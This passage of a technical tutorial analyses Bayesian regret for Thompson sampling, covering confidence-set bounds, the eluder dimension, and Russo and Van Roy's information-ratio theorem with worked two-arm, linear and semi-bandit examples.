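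Sébastien Bubeck and Che-Yu Liu remove the logarithm from the bound in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*. They use the same decomposition, but with a bonus that falls to zero once the learner has pulled an arm $T/K$ times, and prove that Bayesian regret is at most $14\sqrt{KT}$ for every prior. For some priors, every algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$, so a bound that holds for every prior can improve on theirs only by a constant factor.

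### Why the learner needs no confidence set

An optimistic (UCB) algorithm pulls the arm with the largest $U_t(a)$. Its regret has a similar decomposition. Since $U_t(A_t) \ge U_t(A^*)$,

$$\mu_{A^*} - \mu_{A_t} \le [\mu_{A^*} - U_t(A^*)] + [U_t(A_t) - \mu_{A_t}].$$

For an optimistic algorithm, this works only for the $U_t$ that the algorithm uses to choose its arms. If $U_t$ is too wide, the algorithm wastes pulls on bad arms, and if it is too narrow, the algorithm may abandon the best one. Thompson sampling does not use $U_t$, so an analyst can choose it afterwards, and any choice that gives a good bound is valid for the same algorithm. For example, Bubeck and Liu took the idea for their sharper $U_t$ from MOSS, an optimistic algorithm that Audibert and Bubeck had designed in 2009. Optimistic learners needed a new algorithm to use the sharper bound, whereas Thompson sampling needed only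 a new proof.

In exchange, Thompson sampling has a weaker guarantee than UCB in one respect. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) prove both decompositions in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*. The UCB decomposition holds in any fixed environment, but the Thompson sampling decomposition holds only on average over the prior, because $A_t$ and $A^*$ have matching distributions only when the environment is random.

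Many UCB proofs bound the total width for every possible sequence of actions, so the bounds also hold for the actions Thompson sampling takes. Russo and Van Roy used this to convert existing UCB results into Bayesian regret bounds for Thompson sampling, including one for linear models in which most coefficients are zero.

Russo and Van Roy also simulated a linear-Gaussian problem with 10 features and 100 actions, over 1,000 rounds and 5,000 trials. Average regret was 97.5 for Thompson sampling, and 198.7 and 339.7 for two UCB algorithms with published confidence bounds, even though they gave the weaker UCB algorithm the true length of $\theta$. They attribute the UCB algorithms' higher regret to confidence bounds that were too loose. When they tuned the width of a simple UCB rule to this problem, its average regret fell to 68.9, below Thompson sampling's, but the tuning required knowing the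 horizon in advance.

### The eluder dimension

The K-arm bound is useless with millions or infinitely many actions. Learning can still be fast if one action's reward gives information about the others. We write $f(a)$ for the mean reward of action $a$. We assume that the true $f$ belongs to a known class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions with values between 0 and $C$, and that the noise is *σ-sub-Gaussian*, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$.

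The proof now needs a set of plausible functions instead of one interval per arm. Let $\hat f_t$ be the function in $\mathcal{F}$ that fits the past rewards best by least squares, and let

$$\mathcal{F}_t = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \sum_{s<t}\big(f(A_s) - \hat f_t(A_s)\big)^2 \le \beta \Big\}.$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, setting $\beta = 8\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ ensures that $\mathcal{F}_t$ contains the true function in every round with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. The width of $\mathcal{F}_t$ at an action is the largest difference between the values of any two of its functions at that action. The decomposition again bounds Bayesian regret by the expected total width at the chosen actions, plus a small term for the case where some $\mathcal{F}_t$ excludes the true function.

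How quickly the widths shrink depends on how much past actions reveal about new ones. Russo and Van Roy call an action $a$ *ε-dependent* on actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ if every pair of functions $f, g \in \mathcal{F}$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(a_i) - g(a_i)\big)^2} \le \epsilon$$

also satisfies $|f(a) - g(a)| \le \epsilon$. Otherwise $a$ is *ε-independent* of them: two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier actions and still differ noticeably at $a$. The *eluder dimension* $\dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \epsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, each action is $\epsilon'$-independent of those before it. The name comes from an imaginary opponent who keeps showing the learner actions it does not yet understand, for as long as possible.

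For example, suppose a doctor has two drugs, each of which either adds 1 to a patient's expected outcome or does nothing, and the effects add up. There are four treatments: neither drug, drug A, drug B, or both. The class has four functions, one for each combination of working and useless drugs. The mean outcome under drug A doesn't determine the effect of drug B, but the mean outcomes under each drug alone determine those of the other two treatments. Starting with the combined treatment doesn't help the opponent, because the outcome under one single drug then determines the rest. The eluder dimension is therefore 2 for any $\epsilon < 1$, although there are four actions. With ten drugs there are 1,024 treatments, but knowing the effect of each drug alone is still enough to predict the mean outcome of every treatment.

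The eluder dimension limits how often the learner can choose an action about which it is very uncertain. If the width at $A_t$ exceeds $\epsilon$, two functions in $\mathcal{F}_t$ differ by more than $\epsilon$ there. If $A_t$ is also $\epsilon$-dependent on a group of earlier actions, the squared differences between these functions on that group must sum to more than $\epsilon^2$. But both functions are close to $\hat f_t$, so their squared differences over all past actions sum to at most $4\beta$. Therefore $A_t$ can be $\epsilon$-dependent on fewer than $4\beta/\epsilon^2$ disjoint groups.

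Now take all the actions whose width exceeded $\epsilon$ and sort them, in order, into groups in which each action is independent of the earlier ones. A group can hold at most $d = \dim_E(\mathcal{F},\epsilon)$ actions. If there were too many actions, the groups would fill up and some action would depend on all of them, which the previous step rules out. The result is

$$\#\{t \le T : \text{width at } A_t > \epsilon\} \le \Big(\frac{4\beta}{\epsilon^2} + 1\Big)\dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \epsilon).$$

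Large widths are therefore rare, and the total over $T$ rounds grows only like $\sqrt{T}$. With $d_E = \dim_E(\mathcal{F}, 1/T)$, a finite class has

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le 1 + (d_E + 2)C + 8\sigma\sqrt{2\, d_E\, T \log(2|\mathcal{F}|T)}.$$

Russo and Van Roy have $d_E + 1$ in place of $d_E + 2$. The extra $C$ comes from counting failures once for each part of the decomposition, as Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh do.

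For infinite classes, Russo and Van Roy replace $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ with the *Kolmogorov dimension*, which measures how fast the number of functions needed to approximate the class grows as the approximation gets finer. The Kolmogorov dimension captures the risk of overfitting, while the eluder dimension captures how well observations carry over to untried actions.

For a linear model with $d$ features, the Kolmogorov dimension is at most of order $d$ and the eluder dimension at most of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. The second bound follows from the determinant of $V = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(a_i)\phi(a_i)^\top$ for a suitable $\lambda > 0$. Each action that is independent of its predecessors multiplies this determinant by at least 1.5. If the feature vectors have bounded length, the determinant after $k$ actions can grow only about as fast as $k^d$. Exponential growth soon exceeds this limit,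 so a sequence of independent actions must end. The regret is therefore $O(d\sqrt{T}\log T)$, with no dependence on the number of actions, and no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of $\log T$.

The eluder dimension can be very large for models only slightly more complicated than linear functions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* points out that it is exponential for a single ReLU neuron, a linear function with its negative values replaced by zero. A different algorithm can do better on that class, so a large eluder dimension does not prove that a problem is hard. Foster, Rakhlin, Simchi-Levi and Xu later proposed a variant that compares functions with one fixed function instead of with each other. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this variant is never larger than the original and is enough for all the applications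 in the literature.

### Easy to predict, slow to optimise

Statistical learning theory already had a standard measure of complexity for classes of 0–1 functions, the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. If the VC dimension is small, a learner can predict well after few random examples, but Russo and Van Roy show with a simple example that it may still be slow to find the best action.

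It is the earlier problem of finding the one arm that gives a reward of 1, now with $n$ actions and without the extra arm that revealed the answer. If the task is to predict the reward of a randomly chosen action, always predicting 0 is wrong only $1/n$ of the time. The VC dimension is 1, because no function in the class assigns a reward of 1 to two actions.

But the learner has to find the good action to earn rewards, and each failure rules out only one candidate. Thompson sampling has an expected regret of $(n-1)/2$ if there is time to finish the search, and no algorithm can do better without the revealing arm. The eluder dimension is $n-1$, not $n$ as Russo and Van Roy state, because the first $n-1$ values determine the last one.

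The two dimensions differ because they use different notions of dependence. For the VC dimension, one action depends on another if observing the other *could* restrict its value. In the example, any two actions are dependent because a reward of 1 would reveal which action is good, but the learner will usually see a 0. The eluder dimension treats an action as dependent only if the earlier observations are certain to determine its value, at least approximately. If the actions are instead all the numbers between 0 and 1, with the good one drawn uniformly, every algorithm has expected regret $T$. Any useful bound must therefore depend on the class of functions.

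### What the bound leaves out of the prior

In their 2014 paper, Russo and Van Roy call the set of possible reward models *hard knowledge*, and beliefs about which of them are more likely *soft knowledge*. The K-arm and eluder bounds use only hard knowledge, so they don't depend on the probabilities the prior assigns to those models.

Suppose there are 10 arms and the prior gives arm 1 a 99.9% chance of being the best. By probability matching, Thompson sampling pulls some other arm with probability 0.001 in each round, averaged over histories. It can make a mistake only if it pulls an arm other than arm 1 or if arm 1 is not the best, and the probability that either happens is at most 0.002. Its Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore at most 20. The confidence-set bound is 3,860, the same as when the prior gives no information about which arm is best.

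The bound also doesn't improve when the learner already has data. A learner that starts with a posterior from a million past observations gets the same guarantee as one that starts from scratch, provided the same environments remain possible. In the K-arm proof, this is because $U_t$ uses only average rewards and the number of pulls.

Gaussian priors are a partial exception. For these priors, Russo and Van Roy build $U_t$ from the posterior mean and standard deviation, and their bound includes the maximum information that any $T$ observations could provide about the reward function. This quantity is smaller when the prior variances are smaller, but the prior means do not appear in the bound, even though an arm with a much higher prior mean is almost certain to be the best.

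Some results apply only to special priors. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* considers two arms whose means the learner knows, without knowing which arm has which mean. It bounds the regret of a version of Thompson sampling by $\Delta + 578/\Delta$ at every horizon, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the means. In 2013, Bubeck and Liu called extending such results to arbitrary priors a challenging open problem. A year later, Russo and Van Roy proved bounds that depend on the entropy of $A^*$ and fall to zero as the learner becomes certain which arm is best.

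## Bounding Bayesian regret with the information ratio

The confidence-set proof bounds how often a learner can be very uncertain about the arm it pulls. Russo and Van Roy's proof (2014; journal version 2016) instead compares the reward a learner gives up in a round with how much it learns about the best arm in that round. The learner's initial uncertainty about which arm is best, $\mathbb{H}(A^*)$, then limits its total regret.

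### Squared regret per nat

Fix a history $h_t$ and write $\mathbb{H}_t(A^*)$ for the entropy of the best arm under the posterior $\rho_t$. The expected regret of round $t$ and its information gain are

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*}(\theta) - \mu_{A_t}(\theta) \mid h_t], \qquad g_t = \mathbb{H}_t(A^*) - \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{H}_{t+1}(A^*) \mid h_t].$$

The *information ratio* is

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{r_t^2}{g_t}.$$

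The information ratio is the squared regret per nat of information about the best arm. If $r_t$ and $g_t$ are both zero, we set the ratio to zero. If the learner expects to lose reward and learn nothing, the ratio is infinite.

In the two-arm example, where the success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in an unknown order, Thompson sampling chooses its first arm uniformly at random. It picks the wrong arm half the time, so $r_1 = 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. The first reward lowers the entropy of $A^*$ by 0.0201 nats, so the information ratio is $0.01/0.0201 \approx 0.50$.

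The Beta example gives a similar information ratio, although its two arms have different posteriors. In round 4 the posteriors are $\mathrm{Beta}(3,2)$ and $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, and the expected regret is 0.14. Pulling arm 1 would yield 0.0138 nats of information about which arm is best, and pulling arm 2, which the learner has never tried, would yield 0.0863. Thompson sampling pulls them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.0428 nats. The information ratio is therefore $0.14^2/0.0428 \approx 0.46$.

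The regret is squared because information gain shrinks faster than regret as the arms become more alike. Suppose the success probabilities in the two-arm example were 0.51 and 0.49. The first round's regret would fall by a factor of ten, to 0.01, and its information gain by a factor of about a hundred, to 0.0002, so the ratio would still be 0.50. Without the square, the ratio would rise from 5 to 50, and no single bound would hold for every gap between the probabilities.

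### The general theorem

Suppose the information ratio never exceeds a constant $G$, whatever the round and the history. Then

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{G\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)\,T}.$$

The proof has five steps.

1. **Tower property.** Averaging $r_t$ over all histories gives the expected regret of round $t$, so $\mathrm{BR}_T = \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\big]$.
2. **Definition of the ratio.** Since $r_t^2 \le G g_t$, each $r_t$ is at most $\sqrt{G g_t}$.
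3. **Cauchy–Schwarz.** Applied to the rounds and the histories together, it gives
$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \sqrt{g_t}\Big] \le \sqrt{T\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T g_t\Big]}.$$
4. **Chain rule.** The average of $g_t$ over histories is $I(A^*; Z_t \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_{t-1})$, where $Z_t$ is the pull and reward of round $t$. These terms add up to
$$I(A^*; Z_1, \ldots, Z_T) = \mathbb{H}(A^*) - \mathbb{H}(A^* \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_T).$$
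5. **Entropy is never negative.** The total information gain is therefore at most $\mathbb{H}(A^*)$. Substituting this into step 3 and multiplying by $\sqrt{G}$ gives the theorem.

Steps 4 and 5 use entropy as a fixed limit on the total information the learner can expect to gain about $A^*$. In the two-arm example the limit is 0.693 nats, and a round with regret 0.1 requires at least 0.0201 nats. The learner can therefore expect at most about 34 such rounds, however long it plays. Smaller regret can continue for more rounds because each round requires much less information. Total regret is highest when the information is spread evenly, with $\mathbb{H}(A^*)/T$ nats and a regret of $\sqrt{G\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)/T}$ in every round. Summing this regret over $T$ rounds gives the bound and its $\sqrt{T}$ factor.

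Russo and Van Roy first stated the theorem for Thompson sampling, but none of the five steps uses probability matching. Their 2017 paper, *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proves the theorem for any policy and replaces the upper limit $G$ with the ratio's average over rounds and histories, which can be much smaller.

The theorem is useful only if a policy's information ratio is bounded. In one of the 2017 paper's examples, the learner knows that arm 1 succeeds with probability 1/2. Arm 2 succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and here the better case has prior probability 1/4. A greedy learner pulls arm 1, because arm 2's expected reward is only 0.375. It learns nothing, so it pulls arm 1 forever and loses 0.0625 per round on average. Its information ratio is infinite. Thompson sampling has a higher expected regret in the first round, 0.094, but it gains 0.025 nats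 of information, so its ratio is 0.35.

The theorem also bounds the expected regret of the learner's final choice. Suppose that after $T$ rounds the learner commits to the arm with the highest posterior mean. More data cannot raise the expected regret of this choice, so that regret is no higher than the average over the $T$ rounds, which is at most $\sqrt{G\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)/T}$.

### Why Thompson sampling's ratio is at most K/2

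For rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with $K$ arms has an information ratio of at most $K/2$ under every prior, even if the arms are dependent.

For a fixed history, the proof compares the learner's predictions with those it would make if it knew which arm was best. Let $q_a$ be the posterior probability that arm $a$ is best, $m_a$ its expected reward, and $m_{a|b}$ its expected reward given that arm $b$ is best. Let $\delta_{a|b} = m_{a|b} - m_a$, and let $D_{a|b}$ be the divergence of arm $a$'s reward distribution given that $b$ is best from its distribution without that knowledge.

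The best arm is $a$ with probability $q_a$, and its expected reward is then $m_{a|a}$. Thompson sampling also pulls arm $a$ with probability $q_a$, but independently of the truth, so its expected reward from that arm is $m_a$. Subtracting gives

$$r_t = \sum_a q_a m_{a|a} - \sum_a q_a m_a = \sum_a q_a\,\delta_{a|a}.$$

The learner's expected regret is the average amount by which an arm's expected reward would rise if the learner were told that the arm was best.

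For the information gain, the choice of arm reveals nothing by itself, because the learner makes it using only the history and its own random numbers. All the information comes from the reward. By the second formula for mutual information, a pull of arm $a$ yields $\sum_b q_b D_{a|b}$, and so

$$g_t = \sum_{a,b} q_a q_b\, D_{a|b}.$$

Regret and information gain now both depend on how rewards would differ if the learner knew the best arm. The rest is a chain of inequalities:

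$$\begin{aligned} r_t^2 = \Big(\sum_a q_a\,\delta_{a|a}\Big)^2 &\le K\sum_a q_a^2\,\delta_{a|a}^2 \\ &\le K\sum_{a,b} q_a q_b\,\delta_{a|b}^2 \\ &\le \frac{K}{2}\sum_{a,b} q_a q_b\, D_{a|b} = \frac{K}{2}\,g_t. \end{aligned}$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz over the $K$ arms. The second adds the terms with $a \ne b$, which are nonnegative. The third is Pinsker's inequality, which gives $\delta_{a|b}^2 \le \tfrac12 D_{a|b}$.

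| Expression | Value in round 1 of the two-arm example | Does the step rely on Thompson sampling? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared regret, rewritten with $\delta_{a\mid a}$ | 0.0100 | Yes, by probability matching |
| After Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.0100 | No |
| After adding the terms with $a \ne b$ | 0.0200 | No |
| After Pinsker's inequality | 0.0201 | No |
| $K/2$ times the information gain | 0.0201 | Yes, by probability matching |

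For another policy, which pulls arm $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, the regret is $\sum_a q_a m_{a|a} - \sum_a \pi_a m_a$. The two sums no longer pair up arm by arm. For example, the greedy learner above never pulls arm 2, so the possibility that arm 2 is better adds to its regret but not to its information.

The table also shows why the ratio in the example is 0.50, below the general limit of 1. Nearly all the slack comes from the terms with $a \ne b$, which measure what a pull of arm $a$ reveals about whether some other arm is best. The proof does not use these terms. In the two-arm example they are as large as the terms with $a = b$, because a success on arm 1 is evidence against arm 2. In structured problems they can be far larger, which is why a linear model with $d$ features has a ratio of at most $d/2$ regardless of the number of arms.

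Combining the limit $K/2$ with the general theorem gives

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 K\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)\,T}.$$

The proof uses bounded rewards only to apply Pinsker's inequality. Russo and Van Roy extend the result to rewards that are $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian given the history, where the information ratio is at most $2K\sigma^2$. Rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy this with $\sigma = 1/2$, which gives $K/2$ again. $\sigma$ must account for the learner's uncertainty about an arm's mean as well as the noise. For example, if the noise has variance 1 and the mean has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, then $\sigma^2$ is 2.

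### The two-arm example over 1,000 rounds

The theorem applies with a value of $G$ below 1 only if the information ratio is at most $G$ in every round. If the posterior probability of case 1 is $p$, Thompson sampling makes a mistake with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the information ratio is just below this probability. The ratio is highest at $p = 1/2$, which is the value of $p$ in the first round, so $G = 0.497$ is valid in every round.

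With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\mathbb{H}(A^*) = 0.693$, the bounds compare as follows:

| | Bayesian regret over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Confidence-set bound | 475 |
| Information-ratio bound with $G = K/2 = 1$ | 26.3 |
| Information-ratio bound with $G = 0.497$ | 18.6 |
| Actual value for Thompson sampling | 3.4 |

The confidence-set bound is uninformative here, since even pulling the wrong arm every round would give a regret of only 200. Both information-ratio bounds are informative, but they grow with $\sqrt{T}$, reaching 263 and 186 after 100,000 rounds, while the actual regret stays at 3.4.

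The regret stops growing because the posterior soon concentrates on the true case. Let $n$ be the number of outcomes that favour the true case minus the number that favour the other. Thompson sampling errs with probability $1/(1+1.5^n)$, and $n$ rises by 0.2 per round on average. Over an unlimited horizon, the learner spends an expected 5 rounds at each count $n \ge 0$ and $5/1.5^k$ rounds at each negative count $-k$. Weighting these by the error probabilities and summing gives an expected 17.2 mistakes, each of which adds 0.2 to the regret.

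Using one constant $G$ for all rounds makes the bound much looser. As the posterior settles, the mistake probability falls towards zero and the information ratio falls with it, so the ratio averages only about 0.017 over the 1,000 rounds. With this average in place of $G$, the 2017 version of the theorem gives a bound of 3.44, which matches the actual regret to two decimal places. The match is this close because the ratio and the information gain are both almost exactly proportional to $p(1-p)$, so Cauchy–Schwarz loses almost nothing. But calculating the average ratio requires knowing how fast the posterior settles, which is enough to calculate the regret directly. The version with a constant $G$ needs only the number of arms and the entropy.

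*Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* analyses the same example with Gaussian rewards of variance 1. If the means differ by $\Delta$, the odds of the wrong case after $t$ pulls are

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{t\Delta^2}{2} + \Delta S_t\Big),$$

where $S_t$ is a sum of $t$ independent noise terms and has typical size $\sqrt{t}$. The first term in the exponent wins once $t$ is well above $4/\Delta^2$, so the chance of a mistake then falls exponentially and total regret is bounded. The constants in the proof are generous, though. For $\Delta = 0.2$, the bound $\Delta + 578/\Delta$ is about 2,890. The information-ratio bound for this Gaussian problem, about $1.67\sqrt{T}$, is lower until roughly 3 million rounds.

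The $\sqrt{T}$ rate is loose for any fixed gap, but a bound that holds for every gap cannot grow more slowly. In the symmetric two-arm problem, the information ratio is below 1/2 whatever the gap, so the regret is at most $0.589\sqrt{T}$. This bound is within a factor of 2.3 of $0.265\sqrt{T}$, the regret Kobzar and Kohn found for the best policy at the hardest gaps.

### What a better prior is worth

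Unlike the confidence-set bound, the information-ratio bound falls when the learner is already nearly sure which arm is best. Suppose there are ten arms, and the prior gives arm 1 a 0.9 chance of being the best and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. The entropy is

$$\mathbb{H}(A^*) = -0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{9} \approx 0.545,$$

compared with $\log 10 \approx 2.303$ for a uniform prior. Over 10,000 rounds, with $G = K/2 = 5$, the bounds are:

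| Prior probability that arm 1 is best | $\mathbb{H}(A^*)$ | Information-ratio bound | Confidence-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (uniform) | 2.303 | 339 | 3,860 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 165 | 3,860 |
| 0.99 | 0.078 | 62 | 3,860 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 22 | 3,860 |

Replacing a uniform prior with a prior of 0.9 removes about three quarters of the entropy but only halves the bound, because the bound depends on the square root of the entropy. In the last row, counting mistakes directly gave a slightly better limit of 20. But that limit grows in proportion to $T$, so over a million rounds it would be 2,000, compared with 225 from the information ratio.

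The bound is even lower if some arms have no chance of being best. Thompson sampling never pulls those arms, so Russo and Van Roy leave them out of $K$. If only two of ten arms could be best, $G$ is 1 instead of 5.

Earlier data help in the same way as a better prior, because the proof can start from any history, with $\mathbb{H}_t(A^*)$ in place of $\mathbb{H}(A^*)$. Suppose the learner in the two-arm example has seen ten more outcomes favouring case 1 than case 2. The remaining entropy is 0.086 nats, and the bound on the learner's regret over the next 1,000 rounds is 6.5, down from 18.6 at the start.

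The entropy $\mathbb{H}(A^*)$ measures only uncertainty about which arm is best. It is zero if the same arm is best in every environment the learner considers possible, even if the learner is unsure of every success probability. A bound Li proved in 2013 used the entropy of the mean rewards instead. According to Russo and Van Roy, that entropy is never smaller than $\mathbb{H}(A^*)$ and can be much larger. Li's bound also grew as $T^{2/3}$ and required the learner to pull arms uniformly at random in many rounds.

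With a uniform prior, the information-ratio bound is $\sqrt{\tfrac12 K T\log K}$, which has a factor of $\sqrt{\log K}$ that Bubeck and Liu's bound of $14\sqrt{KT}$ lacks. This hardly matters in practice, because the information-ratio bound is smaller unless the entropy exceeds 392 nats, which would take more than $10^{170}$ arms. A more serious problem is that entropy can grow without limit as the set of actions gets finer, even if neighbouring actions are almost equally good. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, therefore measure information about a coarser target.

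### The sum of squared regrets

In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu and colleagues restate the result in 2025 without a horizon. Adding up $r_t^2 \le G g_t$ over all rounds, and using the budget on the total information gain, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t^2\Big] \le G\,\mathbb{H}(A^*).$$

The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms. For Thompson sampling, the right-hand side is $2K\sigma^2\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)$ when rewards are $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian and $\tfrac12 K\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)$ when they lie between 0 and 1. The proof is the same as the earlier one but omits the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to this result gives the $\sqrt{T}$ bound for every $T$.

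By probability matching, the entropy of the best arm equals the entropy of Thompson sampling's choice. Qu and colleagues show that the information gain equals the expected divergence of the next round's pulling probabilities from the current ones. If the expected regret in a round is large, the expected change in these probabilities must therefore be noticeable too.

The restatement implies that the expected number of rounds with $r_t \ge \epsilon$ is at most $G\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)/\epsilon^2$, even over an unlimited horizon. For ten arms with a uniform prior and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is about 1,150 rounds. In the two-arm example with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 138 rounds, while the actual number is about 33.

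For the two-arm example, the sum of squares is about 0.25 and its upper bound $G\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)$ is 0.34, so this part of the argument is fairly tight. Most of the slack comes from converting back to ordinary regret, where a sum of 0.25 gives a bound of 15.8 over 1,000 rounds. The conversion is exact only if regret is the same in every round, and here nearly all of it comes early.

Qu and colleagues explain why they sum squares and not some other power. For a power $p > 1$, the same conversion gives

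$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le T^{1-1/p}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t^p\Big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p > 2$, the resulting bound grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so it is weaker than necessary. With $p < 2$, no limit on the sum can hold for every prior, because the resulting bound would grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ and contradict the lower bound of $\sqrt{KT}/20$.

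## Computing the ratio for structured, very large and contextual problems

The upper bound of $K/2$ on Thompson sampling's information ratio covers the worst case, in which pulling an arm gives information about that arm alone. If one arm's reward is also evidence about others, the ratio has a smaller upper bound, and the general theorem then gives a tighter upper bound on regret.

### When every pull reveals every reward

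In the opposite extreme, *full information*, the learner sees after each round the reward every arm would have given. For example, someone who buys one of $K$ stocks each day can look up the prices of the rest.

Let $Z$ be the full list of rewards in a round, and let $D_b$ be the divergence of its distribution given that arm $b$ is best from its distribution without that knowledge. As before, $q_a$ is the posterior probability that arm $a$ is best, and $\delta_{a|b}$ is the change in arm $a$'s expected reward on learning that $b$ is best. Each arm's reward is part of $Z$, so Pinsker's inequality gives $\delta_{a|a} \le \sqrt{D_a/2}$, and

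$$r_t = \sum_a q_a\,\delta_{a|a} \le \sum_a q_a\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_a} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_a q_a D_a} = \sqrt{\tfrac12 g_t}.$$

The second inequality is Jensen's. The last step holds because the learner observes $Z$ whichever arm it pulls. The ratio is therefore at most 1/2 for any number of arms, as Russo and Van Roy proved. In the example with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a learner that saw two independent rewards per round, one from each arm, would gain 0.0395 nats in the first round instead of 0.0201, which would make its ratio 0.25 instead of 0.50.

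### Linear rewards

Now suppose the learner again sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, but the mean rewards have the linear form $\phi(i)^\top\theta$ with $d$ features. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The ratio is then at most $d/2$, and the proof puts all the numbers $\delta_{i|j}$ into one $K \times K$ matrix:

$$M_{ij} = \sqrt{q_i q_j}\;\delta_{i|j}.$$

The sum of the diagonal entries, the *trace*, is the regret of the round:

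$$\mathrm{Tr}(M) = \sum_i q_i\,\delta_{i|i} = r_t.$$

The sum of all the squared entries is the squared *Frobenius norm*. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most half the information gain:

$$\|M\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} q_i q_j\,\delta_{i|j}^2 \le \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j D_{i|j} = \tfrac12 g_t.$$

It remains to compare the trace with the Frobenius norm. If $M$ has rank $k$, its singular value decomposition is $M = \sum_{l=1}^k s_l u_l v_l^\top$, where the $s_l$ are positive and the $u_l$ and $v_l$ are unit vectors. Then

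$$\mathrm{Tr}(M) = \sum_{l=1}^k s_l\, v_l^\top u_l \le \sum_{l=1}^k s_l \le \sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^k s_l^2} = \sqrt{k}\,\|M\|_F.$$

The first inequality holds because the inner product of two unit vectors is at most 1, and the second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Combining the three results gives $r_t^2 \le \tfrac12 k\,g_t$, so the information ratio is at most half the rank of $M$.

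Linearity limits the rank. Let $m$ be the posterior mean of $\theta$ and $m^{(j)}$ its mean given that arm $j$ is best. Then $\delta_{i|j} = \phi(i)^\top(m^{(j)} - m)$, so

$$M_{ij} = \big(\sqrt{q_i}\,\phi(i)\big)^\top\big(\sqrt{q_j}\,(m^{(j)} - m)\big).$$

$M$ is therefore the product of a $K \times d$ matrix and a $d \times K$ matrix, and its rank is at most $d$.

The two-arm example shows the argument at its tightest. In the first round, learning which arm is best raises that arm's expected reward by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1, so

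$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & -0.05 \\ -0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace and the Frobenius norm are both 0.1, and the rank is 1, so the ratio is at most 0.5. Its actual value is 0.497. The rank is below 2 because the $\delta_{i|j}$ for a given arm $i$ average to zero over $j$. This holds for every prior, so the rank is at most $K - 1$, and the bound of $K/2$ improves to $(K-1)/2$.

With linear rewards, the general theorem gives

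$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, d\,\mathbb{H}(A^*)\,T}.$$

Suppose a problem has $d = 10$ features, 100,000 rounds and $2^{20}$ actions (about a million), each equally likely to be best. The entropy of the best action is then $20\log 2 \approx 13.9$ nats.

| What the learner can use | Limit on the ratio | Bound on Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the pulled arm, no structure | $K/2 = 524{,}288$ | 852,500 |
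| Reward of the pulled arm, linear in 10 features | $d/2 = 5$ | 2,630 |
| Rewards of all arms | $1/2$ | 833 |

Regret cannot exceed 100,000 here, so the first bound is uninformative. The second limits average regret to 0.026 per round, even though the learner can try at most a tenth of the actions. A 2007 lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ for every linear problem.

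### Choosing several items at once

An action can be a combination of choices, as when a funder supports up to $m$ of $d$ projects in each round and its reward is the sum of their outcomes divided by $m$. This reward is linear in $d$ features, so the ratio is at most $d/2$. If the funder also sees the outcome of each supported project, which is called *semi-bandit* feedback, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most $d/(2m^2)$, assuming that each outcome lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ and that the outcomes of different projects are independent given the history.

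The proof works with projects instead of sets of projects. Let $p_i$ be the posterior probability that project $i$ belongs to the best set, and $\eta_i$ the amount by which its expected outcome would rise if the funder learned that it did. By probability matching, Thompson sampling also selects project $i$ with probability $p_i$, so

$$(m\,r_t)^2 = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^d p_i\eta_i\Big)^2 \le d\sum_{i=1}^d p_i^2\eta_i^2 \le \frac d2\, g_t.$$

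The last inequality uses independence, which lets the information from the separate outcomes add up. Without independence, the bound can fail. Suppose each arm in the two-arm example is a bundle of five projects that always have identical outcomes. Seeing all five outcomes reveals no more than seeing one, so the ratio is still 0.50, which exceeds the bound $d/(2m^2) = 0.2$.
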